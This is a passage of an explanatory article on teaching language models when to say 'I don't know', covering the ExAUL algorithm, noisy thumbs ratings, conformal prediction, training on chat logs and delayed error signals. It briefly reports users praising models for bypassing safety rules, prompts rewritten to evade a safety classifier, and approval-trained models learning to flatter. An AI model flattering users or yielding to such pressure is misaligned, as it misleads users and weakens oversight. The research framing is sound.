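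In the first round, the draft scores 0.6. ExAUL draws the threshold 0.25, shows the draft and receives a thumbs-down. Thresholds 0 and 0.5 would have shown the same draft and received the same verdict, so ExAUL charges all three. Lee and colleagues call this feedback unlocking. The charge is the loss divided by the probability of drawing any of the three, plus a small constant γ:

0.91 / (0.6 + 0.063) = 1.37

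As in EXP3-ABS, the division makes up for unobserved losses, and γ keeps an unlikely draw from producing a very large loss estimate. ExAUL then multiplies the three probabilities by e^(−η × 1.37), or 0.84 with the learning rate η at 0.127, and rescales all five so they add up to 100%. The paper sets η to √(ln H / T) for H thresholds, and γ to half of that.

In the second round, the draft scores 0.8, ExAUL draws the threshold 1, and the user sees "I don't know". The user gives no thumbs up or down, but the loss for abstaining is known anyway. Only threshold 1 would have withheld this draft, so ExAUL assigns a loss of 0.18 / (0.221 + 0.063) = 0.64 to that threshold alone.

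In the third round, the draft scores 0.9. ExAUL draws a threshold of 0.75, so it shows the draft, and the user gives a thumbs-up. The loss is 0, so no probability changes. A threshold gains probability only when ExAUL assigns a loss to other thresholds.

| Threshold | Start | After a thumbs-down at score 0.6 | After abstaining at score 0.8 | After a thumbs-up at score 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 18.6% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
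| 0.25 | 20.0% | 18.6% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| 0.5 | 20.0% | 18.6% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| 0.75 | 20.0% | 22.1% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 22.1% | 20.8% | 20.8% |

The threshold 0.75 is now the most likely to be chosen, because it would have withheld the wrong draft and shown the other two. The penalty for abstaining also keeps one-sided feedback from making ExAUL abstain indefinitely. Each abstention makes the thresholds that caused it less likely, so after many abstentions ExAUL eventually returns to lower thresholds.

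Unlocking matters more when there are many thresholds. Exp3-IX, the general bandit algorithm that ExAUL extends, assigns a loss only to the threshold it drew. With 1,000 thresholds, 30,000 questions and 95% confidence, ExAUL's regret is at most about 2,070. The corresponding limit for Exp3-IX is above 40,000, which guarantees nothing because each loss is at most 1, so regret can't exceed 30,000 anyway.

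### From regret to selective risk

Lee and colleagues use a lemma to turn a limit on regret into a limit on wrong answers. The lemma applies to any algorithm with low regret, and deriving it only requires comparing the learner with the threshold that always abstains.

Suppose the learner answers N of T questions and gets W of them wrong. Multiplied by 1 + κ, its total loss is κW + (T − N)(1 + κα). Always abstaining would have cost T(1 + κα). The learner's loss exceeds that of the best threshold by its regret R, so it cannot exceed that of always abstaining by more than R. This gives

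κW − N(1 + κα) ≤ (1 + κ)R

and, after dividing by κN,

W/N ≤ α + 1/κ + (1 + κ)R/(κN)

The left side is the selective risk. When κ is √T and regret grows no faster than √T, both extra terms shrink toward 0 as long as the model keeps answering a reasonable share of the questions. If it answers very few, N is small and the limit becomes useless.

The guarantee is loose at realistic scales. With 1,000 thresholds, 30,000 questions and half of them answered, it allows a selective risk of about 24% when the target is 10%. Reducing the excess to one percentage point would take about six million questions.

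### Tests with simulated ratings

The algorithm does much better in experiments than its guarantee requires. Lee and colleagues tested it with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder Natural Questions. Most runs used 30,000 questions and 1,000 thresholds. On Natural Questions, with a target of 20%, the selective risks were:

| Method | GPT-5.4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
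|---|---|---|
| Always answering | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Exp3-IX, where a verdict informs one threshold | 24.6% | 34.4% |
| ExAUL | 18.1% | 19.9% |
| Full feedback, including on withheld drafts | 16.6% | 17.2% |

In other runs, the questions changed partway through. When the stream switched abruptly from TriviaQA to Natural Questions, the selective risk of Exp3-IX rose sharply, while ExAUL kept its risk under control. ExAUL also stayed close to the target risk when the stream moved to medical exam questions, though it abstained more.

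An average over a whole stream can hide a weak subject. In runs of 60,000 questions with a 10% target, selective risk rose with the share of Natural Questions:

| Stream | 20% Natural Questions | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, mixed throughout | 7.0% | 8.7% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mixed throughout | 8.2% | 9.3% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.4, TriviaQA first | 7.2% | 8.3% | 9.3% | 11.1% |
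| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA first | 8.4% | 9.4% | 10.7% | 12.4% |

Within these streams, selective risk stayed at roughly 16% to 21% on Natural Questions and 5% to 7% on TriviaQA. Even in a stream that met the target overall, a user who asked only questions like those in Natural Questions would have received wrong answers at about twice the target rate.

In the adversarial test, GPT-5.4-mini used the record of which questions ExAUL had answered or declined to choose new ones meant to make it fail. It began with only hard questions, which made ExAUL abstain so often that it made few errors. It then mixed hard questions on which the model was overconfident with easy ones on which it was underconfident. Selective risk still stayed under the 20% target over 15,000 questions. The adversary had no information about the algorithm or the scoring function, so it was weaker than the one in the theory.

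The interactive test came closest to ordinary use. GPT-5.4-mini simulated a user who asked about passages of text and moved to a new passage after at most ten turns. GPT-5.4 answered, and a second copy of GPT-5.4-mini judged the answers. After 15,000 questions, selective risk had fallen to about 11%, compared with 19% without abstention. The target was 10%.

The method can also filter a longer answer by treating each factual claim as a separate question. On 3,528 claims written by GPT-5.4-nano, ExAUL cut the share of false claims from 48% to 25%, below its target of 30%, but kept only 32% of the claims. Claims the judge could not verify were left out of the test.

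All of these ratings were simulated. For TriviaQA and Natural Questions, GPT-5.4-nano compared each draft with the reference answer, and its verdicts matched those of human annotators on about 92% of some 4,300 responses. The simulated raters judged every answer the model gave. Real users don't do that, and they seldom have a reference answer to check against.

### When users miss mistakes

The lemma counts thumbs-downs, so its guarantee covers errors only to the extent that users report them. Let r be the true selective risk, m the share of wrong answers that users fail to mark down, and f the share of right answers that they mark down by mistake. The error rate that the algorithm observes is

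observed rate = r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f

and solving for r gives

r = (observed rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

As an invented example, suppose users miss 60% of errors and wrongly mark down 1% of right answers. An observed error rate of 5% then corresponds to a true rate of (0.05 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.6 − 0.01), or about 10%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 103 are wrong, and users mark down 41 of these. They also mark down 9 of the 897 right ones, for a total of 50. A developer who set α at 5% would appear to meet the target, but about twice as many errors as it allows would reach users.

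The same rating mistakes also lower λ, the error cost built into the loss. With accurate ratings, a 5% target implies a λ of about 19. With these ratings, the algorithm accepts any draft whose chance of error is below about 10%, which implies a λ of about 9, a value the developer never chose.

If the developer knew that users give a thumbs down to 40% of wrong answers and 1% of correct ones, they could hold the true error rate at 5% by setting α to 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 3%. Measuring those two rates requires a sample of answers that experts have checked, and the same correction would not work for every subject if users miss more errors in fields they know less about.

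Unrated answers add a second distortion. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, and users rate accurately but rate only 10% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones. Per 1,000 answers, that gives 10 thumbs-downs and 18 thumbs-ups. If the developer ignores unrated answers, the observed error rate is 36%. If the developer counts them as approved, it is 1%. With a 10% target, ExAUL would abstain far too much in the first case and far too little in the second.

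Lee and colleagues tested milder errors by flipping some of the verdicts on Natural Questions, again with a 20% target. Marking 20% of the wrong answers as right raised Llama's selective risk from 19.9% to 22.3%. For GPT-5.4, marking right answers as wrong did more damage. Its selective risk rose from 17.7% when 5% of right answers got a false thumbs-down to 19.9% at 10% and 22.4% at 20%, although extra complaints might be expected to make the system more careful and so reduce errors.

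Ties at the top of the score range probably explain the opposite result. On Natural Questions, 44.5% of GPT-5.4's drafts had the highest possible score, and 14.8% of those were wrong. If users also give a thumbs down to 5% of the correct ones, the observed error rate in this group is 19%, just under the target. At 10%, it is 23%, so even the highest-scoring drafts appear too risky. ExAUL then moves toward abstaining on every question, so selective risk depends on a small number of answers, including those it gave before it had learned much.

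### Conformal methods with full and partial feedback

ExAUL adapts ideas from conformal prediction, a family of methods that output a set of possible answers and guarantee how often the set contains the right one. Adaptive conformal inference, introduced by Gibbs and Candès in 2021, extends this to data that change over time. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) describes the standard update. The set includes every answer whose strangeness score is below a threshold. The threshold rises by η(1 − α) after a miss, which makes later sets larger, and falls by ηα after a hit. With α at 10%, one miss offsets nine hits, so the threshold settles where about one set in ten misses.

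The resulting guarantee is much tighter than ExAUL's. If the scores lie between 0 and 1 and η is 0.05, the miss rate over 30,000 rounds is within 0.07 percentage points of the target, whatever the data. But the method needs feedback after every round on whether the set contained the right answer. If a developer applied the same update to an abstention threshold, there would be no feedback after "I don't know", so a threshold that rose above every score would stay there.

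False reports weaken this guarantee too. Wang and colleagues prove that the possible distortion grows with the difference between the number of hits reported as misses and the number of misses reported as hits. Equal numbers cancel out in that part of the bound, though a second part allows the threshold to drift. In the illustration above, users hide about 62 errors per 1,000 answers and raise 9 false alarms. The difference of 53 per 1,000, or 5.3 percentage points, equals the gap between the observed 5% and the true 10.3%.

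Random mistakes can have the opposite effect from overlooked ones. When Wang and colleagues flipped reports at random in an image classification task with a 10% target, the sets became too large. Most true reports are hits, so random flips create more false misses than false hits. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) likewise found that wrong labels can push the hit rate up or down, depending on the size of the sets.

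One remedy from Wang and colleagues is to ignore reports when the threshold is so extreme that the set must contain every answer or none, because it is then certain whether the set contains the right answer. Thumbs ratings can't be checked this way, because no threshold guarantees that a language model's answer is right.

Several newer methods work with partial feedback. Yang, Kim and Park (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, distinguish two kinds. Under bandit feedback, the learner sees the right label only if its single prediction was right. Under semi-bandit feedback, it sees the right label whenever its prediction set includes that label. Earlier methods for both kinds assumed that the data come independently from a fixed distribution, and their method drops that assumption. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of a factual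 answer resemble bandit feedback, because a thumbs-up confirms the answer but a thumbs-down leaves the right one unknown.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that doesn't use reactions to its predictions. In each round, the algorithm either outputs a set of possible labels or asks for the right one, but never both. Over T rounds, it asks at random with probability 1/T^(1/3), which is about 3% for 30,000 rounds, and uses each label it gets to work out how every threshold would have done. Its hit rate is guaranteed to approach a chosen level as T grows, even with each request counted as a miss.

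One test used a small classifier that sorts prompts for a language model into one safe and 13 harmful categories. The classifier was right about 79% of the time on ordinary prompts and 59% on prompts rewritten to evade it. The algorithm received labels for about 5% of the prompts, while adaptive conformal inference received all of them. The algorithm needed only somewhat larger sets of categories to include the right one equally often.

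To avoid biased ratings, a developer could have experts label a small random sample of questions, as in an audit, and set the threshold using only those labels.

### What one threshold cannot learn

A threshold sets where to cut the list of drafts ranked by score, but it cannot improve the ranking. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, a self-consistency score ranks that answer at the top, and negative feedback to ExAUL cannot move it down. With GPT-5.4 on Natural Questions, any threshold below the maximum score shows all of the drafts tied at that maximum, 14.8% of which are wrong. Meeting a 10% target then practically requires abstaining almost always, even though most of those drafts are right.

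Lee and colleagues also replaced half of the confidence scores with random numbers. Selective risk stayed near the target, but the model answered fewer questions. The guarantee can therefore hold even when the confidence scores are poor, but the model then withholds many right answers.

A single threshold also can't account for errors harming some users more than others. If the drafts for two users' questions are each 80% likely to be right, answering gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points for a user with a λ of 1, but loses an average of 3 points for a user with a λ of 19. If the two drafts have the same score, ExAUL has to show both or withhold both. Its formulas allow verdicts between 0 and 1, so a developer could count a trivial mistake as 0.1 and a serious one as 1. The threshold would then reflect the average harm, which may suit neither user.

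Separate thresholds for different groups would help, but each group would have fewer ratings to learn from. If ten equal groups shared the 30,000 questions and the model answered half of them, the guarantee's allowance above the target would grow from about 14 percentage points to 46 in each group. Learning calibrated probabilities from everyone's ratings and then applying the answer threshold λ/(1 + λ) for each user would use the ratings more efficiently. That requires a better score and a way to find each user's λ, and ExAUL provides neither.

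The paper suggests contextual bandits, which base each decision on features of the question. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) uses one to choose which of several language models should answer each prompt. Because users generally don't evaluate responses, the algorithm can request only m evaluations, from people or a stronger model, for T prompts. At intervals, it requests them for the past prompts it would learn most from. With d features and K models, its regret grows like dT√(K/m), ignoring logarithms, so quadrupling the number of evaluations halves the regret.

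ExAUL uses only a confidence score and a thumbs up or thumbs down for each answer. It discards the question, the answer and anything the user wrote next, including an explanation of what was wrong. A method that used this text could learn that a model is reliable on geography and poor on tax law even when its confidence scores look the same on both.

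## Training on logs of past conversations

The text that ExAUL discards is part of the interaction log, the record of what users asked, what the model did and how users responded. A user who writes "No, the form is due on April 1" says that the model's answer was wrong and gives the right one. Most research on such messages uses two public collections. WildChat holds over a million conversations from people who used OpenAI's models for free in exchange for sharing their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations from a website where people compare models.

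### From a typed correction to training data

The first step is to find the feedback and classify it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, defined five categories. One of them then read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. After removing offensive and non-English ones, 223 were left, and 77 of these contained 101 cases of feedback:

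| What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Points out an error and corrects it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Points out an error without correcting it | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Asks for clarification | "Was it like that?" | 24 |
| Praises or thanks the model | "Thank you!" | 9 |

The user told the model it was wrong in only 31 of the 101 cases, and sometimes meant that it had misunderstood the request. A user may also rephrase a question just because the first version was unclear. Most of this feedback is therefore weak evidence about p, the probability that an answer is right.

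Silence is an even weaker signal. In a sample of 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot, annotators marked 48 errors but found only 11 cases of feedback, so users did not comment on at least three quarters of the errors.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model, Mixtral, to search the whole collection. In the hand-labeled conversations, it flagged 134 passages, including 58 of the 101 real cases. It extracted about 174,000 examples from the full collection, with about 15 negative examples for each positive one.

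Developers can use an extracted correction in several ways. Suppose the model said a tax form was due on March 1, and the user corrected the date to April 1. Developers can give the model's reply a negative reward, which makes it less probable. They can pair it with a reply that says April 1 and apply direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. Or they can train the model to reproduce the corrected reply word for word.

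The pair and the rewritten reply both teach the model to state a date. If the model had no way of knowing the date, it may learn to state dates for other forms just as confidently. A developer could instead pair the wrong date with "I don't know" as the preferred reply. Whether this is better depends on how often the model gets such dates right and how much harm a missed deadline does, and the developer can't learn either from the correction. The methods described below don't build such pairs.

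### What the follow-up messages contain

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. They later dropped one because of a labeling error. Feedback was very common, especially late in a conversation:

| User message | With feedback, LMSYS-Chat-1M | With feedback, WildChat |
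|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 |
| Third | 26 of 32 | 24 of 30 |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 | 26 of 29 |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 |

The LMSYS figures are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the team chose conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. The WildChat conversations were a random sample. In both collections, though, people who got what they wanted may have left early, which would make people who were still trying overrepresented in long conversations.

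Models detected this feedback poorly. With an improved prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. It separated feedback from other messages with 42% accuracy. Labeling every follow-up as feedback would have been about 83% accurate, based on the counts in the table.

Praise was a doubtful reward. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and when Liu and colleagues read them, they found users praising the model for going along with improper requests. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many users were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules and praised it as encouragement. Refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% in WildChat, and were about equally common before praise, criticism and other messages.

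The team then tested whether the content of a complaint helps in training. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to 20,000 logged requests, either from scratch or after reading the user's complaint, and two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, learned from these answers. A simpler method, KTO, used only whether the feedback was positive or negative. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, and on WildBench, which has longer and more complex ones. With WildChat logs, the scores were:

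| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and criticism | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers that use the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

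Using the complaint gave the best results on the short questions but did much worse than ignoring it on the complex ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows them less closely. Much of the improvement came from copying a stronger model, since training on its answers to random requests helped too. Both benchmarks grade response quality, and the study did not measure whether the trained models abstained at the right times or became better calibrated.

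### Rewrites, personas and hindsight

Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2025) introduced reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI) in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. They used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat. In about 26.5% of the messages, the user tried a request again and gave some feedback, while 1.25% were praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were new attempts with feedback.

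In one version of RLHI, the model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rewrites each unsatisfactory answer using the user's follow-up, and DPO then trains it to prefer the rewrite to the original. The training also includes a "persona", a summary of the user's preferences drawn from earlier conversations. In the other version, which needs no follow-up, the model writes 64 answers to a request, a reward model scores them based on the request and the persona, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form the preference pair.

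A judge model compared Llama's answers with ChatGPT's original answers on held-out conversations. Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons before training, 52.0% after training on guided rewrites, and 46.3% after training on rewrites it made without seeing the feedback. Ten human participants preferred the trained model to the original in 72.6% of comparisons. Without a reward model to discard poor rewrites and low-quality data, the gain on held-out conversations shrank from 23.4 percentage points to 2.5.

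That filter could discourage abstention. It removes any rewrite that scores below the original, so if the reward model scores a fluent wrong answer above "I don't know", the model won't be trained on the honest rewrite. Jin and colleagues did not test this; they measured personalization, instruction-following and accuracy, but not abstention or calibration. In a separate test, simulated users pointed to a faulty step in a solution without correcting it, and training on this feedback raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

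Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without rewrites and reward models. Their method shows the model the original request again, this time with the user's next message attached, and calculates how probable each word of the old answer has become. The training signal for a word is

log(probability with the user's message) − log(probability without it)

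If the user writes that the form is due on April 1, the probability of the word "March" might fall from 60% to 6%. The signal is then log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes "March" less probable in that context. When the next message is unrelated to the answer, the signal is close to zero.

The team trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected for their feedback. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers to everyday requests, and from 62.5% to 63.3% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. The gains were smaller with randomly chosen conversations, and Qwen3-8B's score on difficult math and coding prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. None of the reported benchmarks measures calibration or the choice to abstain. The method can lower a model's confidence in a particular wrong word, but it also lowers confidence in a correct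 word when the user wrongly objects to it. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot by itself distinguish benign from adversarial feedback.

A model has trouble judging which corrections are reliable. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) calls this the signal-or-noise dilemma, because feedback that differs sharply from the model's predictions may be valuable knowledge the model lacks or may be noise. Corrections of confident errors always differ sharply from the model's predictions. The paper's system, UNO, turns complaints into rules for better answers, groups similar cases, and measures the gap between the rules and what the model would have predicted. It trains the model on improved answers when the gap is small, and trains a separate critic to suggest revisions when the gap is large.

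UNO did better than direct training on the same data. On tasks with short inputs and long outputs, Qwen3-8B scored 74.4 before training, 77.1 with UNO and 70.4 with plain DPO. Simulated users supplied the feedback, and the benchmark measures task performance but does not measure abstention or calibration separately.

Much of this work optimizes for user approval. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which uses a person's past corrections to steer a model without retraining it, defines its target as the user's subjective satisfaction with a response. A user can be satisfied with a wrong answer, and training on ratings can also teach a model to flatter users.

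### A model that learns every night

The main experiments above all used fixed logs, though UNO also included a second round of feedback collection, and Kleine Buening and colleagues also adapted models to simulated users during their interactions. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) followed small models that kept learning for up to a year. Each day, a model with 0.6 billion parameters attempted 30 shopping tasks for a simulated user, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. A daily exam scored the model from 0 to 100.

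The average score rose from 13 to 62 in a week and stayed there when the model's work was judged against the true outcome. When the model judged its own work, the average reached 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. In year-long runs where the model judged itself and also read the user's words, the average ended at 5, compared with 61 for a run judged against true outcomes.

Kongsilp then added a separate model to judge attempts from users' reactions alone. One simulated user, whose shopping assistant had bought nothing, wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The judge gave the attempt the top score. Three of five runs collapsed after training on just one to three such polite failures on the first night. In WebShop, the shopping simulation, collapsed models stopped buying things. Training had never compared a bad purchase with no purchase, so the models had not learned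 this as caution.

A stricter judge counted only reactions that were clear verdicts. Four of five runs then scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the average of 63 for runs judged by true outcomes. But these four runs had only about two lessons a day, and their scores fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Kongsilp has not established why the scores fell.

Users' reactions can't reveal what the users themselves don't know. In a customer-service test, customers could not see whether the agent had changed their booking correctly, and 80% of the conversations accepted for training were failures. Most of the customers had sincerely thanked the agent. Over 30 days, the share of exam tasks that the larger of two models completed fell from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%, so mislabeled conversations may explain only part of the fall.

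In these experiments the judge, not the model, abstained, by ignoring unclear reactions. The exam counted a refusal as a success on some airline tasks, but it combined these refusals with completed bookings in one score. The study did not measure the model's calibration. All its users were simulated, whereas the company Cursor trains coding tools on real users' reactions.

### Weighting a log by what the old model might have said

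A log overrepresents whatever the old model tended to say. Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this, much as Stripe's audit counts each payment let through as 20. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, describe the method for logs with bandit feedback. Each entry must record the request, the reply, the reward and the propensity, which is the probability that the old model gave that reply. The estimated value of a new model is then the average over the log of

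reward × (new model's probability of the reply) / (old model's probability of the reply)

If the old model gave a certain reply 20% of the time and the new one would give it 60% of the time, each logged instance of that reply counts three times. The estimate is right on average if the old model had some chance of giving every reply that the new one might give. But a reply that the old model very rarely gave can get a very large weight, so practitioners often cap the weights, which introduces some bias.

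Long replies make the problem worse, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its words. If a new model makes each of 200 words 5% more probable, the ratio for the whole reply is about 17,000. Public logs also often lack propensities. The WildChat answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Kleine Buening and colleagues did not have access to those models' word-by-word probabilities, so they accepted a biased training objective.

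Researchers in machine translation met these difficulties earlier. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) explains that commercial systems show only their most probable translation, to spare users worse ones. That translation then has a propensity of 1 and all others have a propensity of 0, which in theory rules out a reliable correction. *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) reports simulations in which training on such logs still improved a system by up to 2 points on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Different sentences share words, so a reward for a word in one translation gives information about using it in another.

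*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that learning from real five-star ratings of translated product titles failed, although similar methods worked in simulation. It attributes the failure to unreliable ratings.

### Ten thousand conversations without an "I don't know"

Suppose a model answered in all 10,000 conversations in a log, and 7,000 of its answers were right and 3,000 wrong. For simplicity, suppose also that every user reacted and judged correctly, so each right answer earned +1 and each wrong one earned −1. Let a be the average reaction that "I don't know" would have received, and let p be the probability that an answer is right. Answering is better when p − (1 − p) is greater than a, so the answer threshold is (1 + a)/2.

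If "I don't know" would have annoyed most users, a might be −0.5, which gives a threshold of 25% and an error penalty λ of 1/3. If most would have appreciated the honesty, a might be 0.5, which gives a threshold of 75% and a λ of 3. The log is the same in both cases, so it provides no evidence about a. It is good evidence about p because it contains no abstentions, which would leave it unknown whether the model's answer was right.

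Inverse propensity weighting does not reveal the gap. A new model that always abstains would give each logged reply a probability of 0, so its estimated value is 0 whatever users think of abstaining. Adding the same number to every reaction should not affect any decision, yet here it changes the threshold completely:

| Reward for right and wrong answers | Estimated value of abstaining | Implied answer threshold |
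|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 and 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 and −2 | 0 | 100% |

Swaminathan and Joachims warn that on a badly chosen scale, a model can look best by avoiding everything in the log (bottom row). They recommend a scale whose worst possible result is 0 (middle row). This is a sensible precaution against untested replies, but it gives "I don't know" the same value as a wrong answer, as an ordinary exam does.

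Logging more conversations would not help. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that, however large the log, the estimate leaves out exactly the expected reward from actions the old system never took. The paper studies three remedies. Forbidding those actions would rule out "I don't know". Filling in a predicted reward requires guessing *a*. Keeping the new model close to the old one worked particularly well in the paper's tests, but here it would keep abstentions rare. The overlap that helped in translation is also missing, because no logged reply resembles an admission of ignorance.

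The missing evidence has to come from new conversations, with either real or simulated users. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses the log for actions it covers and tries only the others on users. *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) teaches a model to ask clarifying questions by generating conversations that contain them and training on each conversation in proportion to its reward. For abstention, however, a simulated user's annoyance at "I don't know" would be the simulator's estimate of a.

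### The same log with 1% abstentions

Now suppose the model abstained in 100 of the 10,000 conversations. If it chose them at random, with a 1% chance each time, every abstention gets a weight of 100, and the estimate of a is the average reaction to the 100 abstentions. If 40 users reacted well (+1) and 60 badly (−1), the estimate is −0.2 and the threshold is 40%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. This is far more precise than the first log, which was compatible with any threshold from 0% to 100%.

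The estimate is an average over all topics and users. If tax questions make up 5% of the log, about five of the 100 abstentions concern tax, and two good reactions out of five are compatible with a threshold from about 5% to 85%. Real users also react less often. If 35% of them left feedback, as in the conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues read, there would be 35 reactions, and a detector that finds 36% of feedback would find about 13 of them.

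A deployed model would rarely abstain at random. If it says "I don't know" only when its confidence falls below a fixed level, the 100 abstentions all come from the questions that are hardest for it. The propensity of abstaining is still 0 for every question above that level, so the log gives no more information about abstaining on those questions than the first log did. Reactions to the 100 abstentions may not predict reactions on easier questions, since users may readily accept not being told next week's lottery numbers but resent the same reply about train times. The log also no longer shows whether the model would have been right on the 100 questions it declined.

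A model whose probability of abstaining varies by question falls between these cases. If it abstains on a question where it had a 0.01% chance of doing so, that conversation gets a weight of 10,000, as much as the whole log. Capping the weight at 100 prevents this but makes abstentions on such questions count for a hundredth of what they should.

Even the random sample measures only how users felt during the conversation. Suppose users fail to notice half of the wrong answers and react to those as if they were right. Wrong answers then average 0, while "I don't know" still averages −0.2. Even an answer that is certain to be wrong then scores higher than abstaining, so training on the log would teach the model never to say "I don't know".

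## Errors that surface late or never

Later events, such as crashes and retractions, are often better evidence of an error than a user's reaction during the conversation, and they may also show how much harm the error did. But they can take months or years to happen, many errors never lead to such an event, and it is often unclear which answer caused the failure.

### Reverted code

Programmers keep unusually good records of later failures. A revert undoes an earlier change, a bug report describes a fault, and an incident report covers a failure of the running product. To train on such an event, a developer traces the faulty lines back to the model output that introduced them and gives that output a negative reward. A revert is evidence about p, although teams also revert working code when plans change. An incident report can also be evidence about the error cost λ, because it often records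 how long the failure lasted and how many customers it affected.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) that open-source projects had accepted. The lines that were later changed or deleted lasted a median of about 40 days. By the end of 2025, with each pull request weighted equally, developers had changed 24% of the lines attributed to supervised assistants such as Copilot and Codex, 38% of those attributed to the autonomous agent Devin, and 34.5% of those written by humans. Only about 36% of the commits that changed the agents' code fixed bugs, so a changed line is weak evidence of a mistake.

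A low revert rate is also ambiguous. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company where pull requests per developer nearly doubled as AI use spread, while the rates of reverts and later fixes stayed flat. Meanwhile, each reviewer's load doubled, and reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Code quality may have held up, or reviewers and users may have noticed a smaller share of the faults.

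Software bugs can stay hidden for a long time. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) cites an earlier study in which security bugs in a typical project had a median lifespan of 438 days, and other bugs lasted even longer. Diagnosis adds to the delay. For bugs in operating-system kernels, *SoK* (2026) reports a median of 35 days and a mean of 138 days from the first observed crash to the fix, and 13% took more than a year. Some bugs never get a fix. In *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, Ding and Le Goues (2021) found that 22% of 23,907 bugs detected by an automated testing service had no verified fix. Among bugs that testers could not reproduce reliably, 86% had none. A training set built only from fixes would omit all of these unfixed bugs.

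### Reopened cases

In customer service, a customer coming back is the usual sign of failure. Intercom, which sells a support assistant called Fin, charges businesses $0.99 when a customer confirms that an answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. It calls the second case an "assumed resolution" and cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help. Intercom normally charges nothing if Fin replies that it has no answer and a member of staff takes over.

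As a training reward, this billing rule would give 0.99 for a right answer, 0.99 for a wrong answer the customer never disputes, and zero for an ordinary "I don't know". Even a disputed wrong answer would score no lower than abstaining, so λ would be zero, as on an ordinary exam. The rule also misses customers who return in a new conversation. A user on Intercom's forum asked the company to report those cases (*Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, 2026). Zendesk, another provider, waits for 72 hours of inactivity and has an AI system check the conversation before counting a case as resolved.

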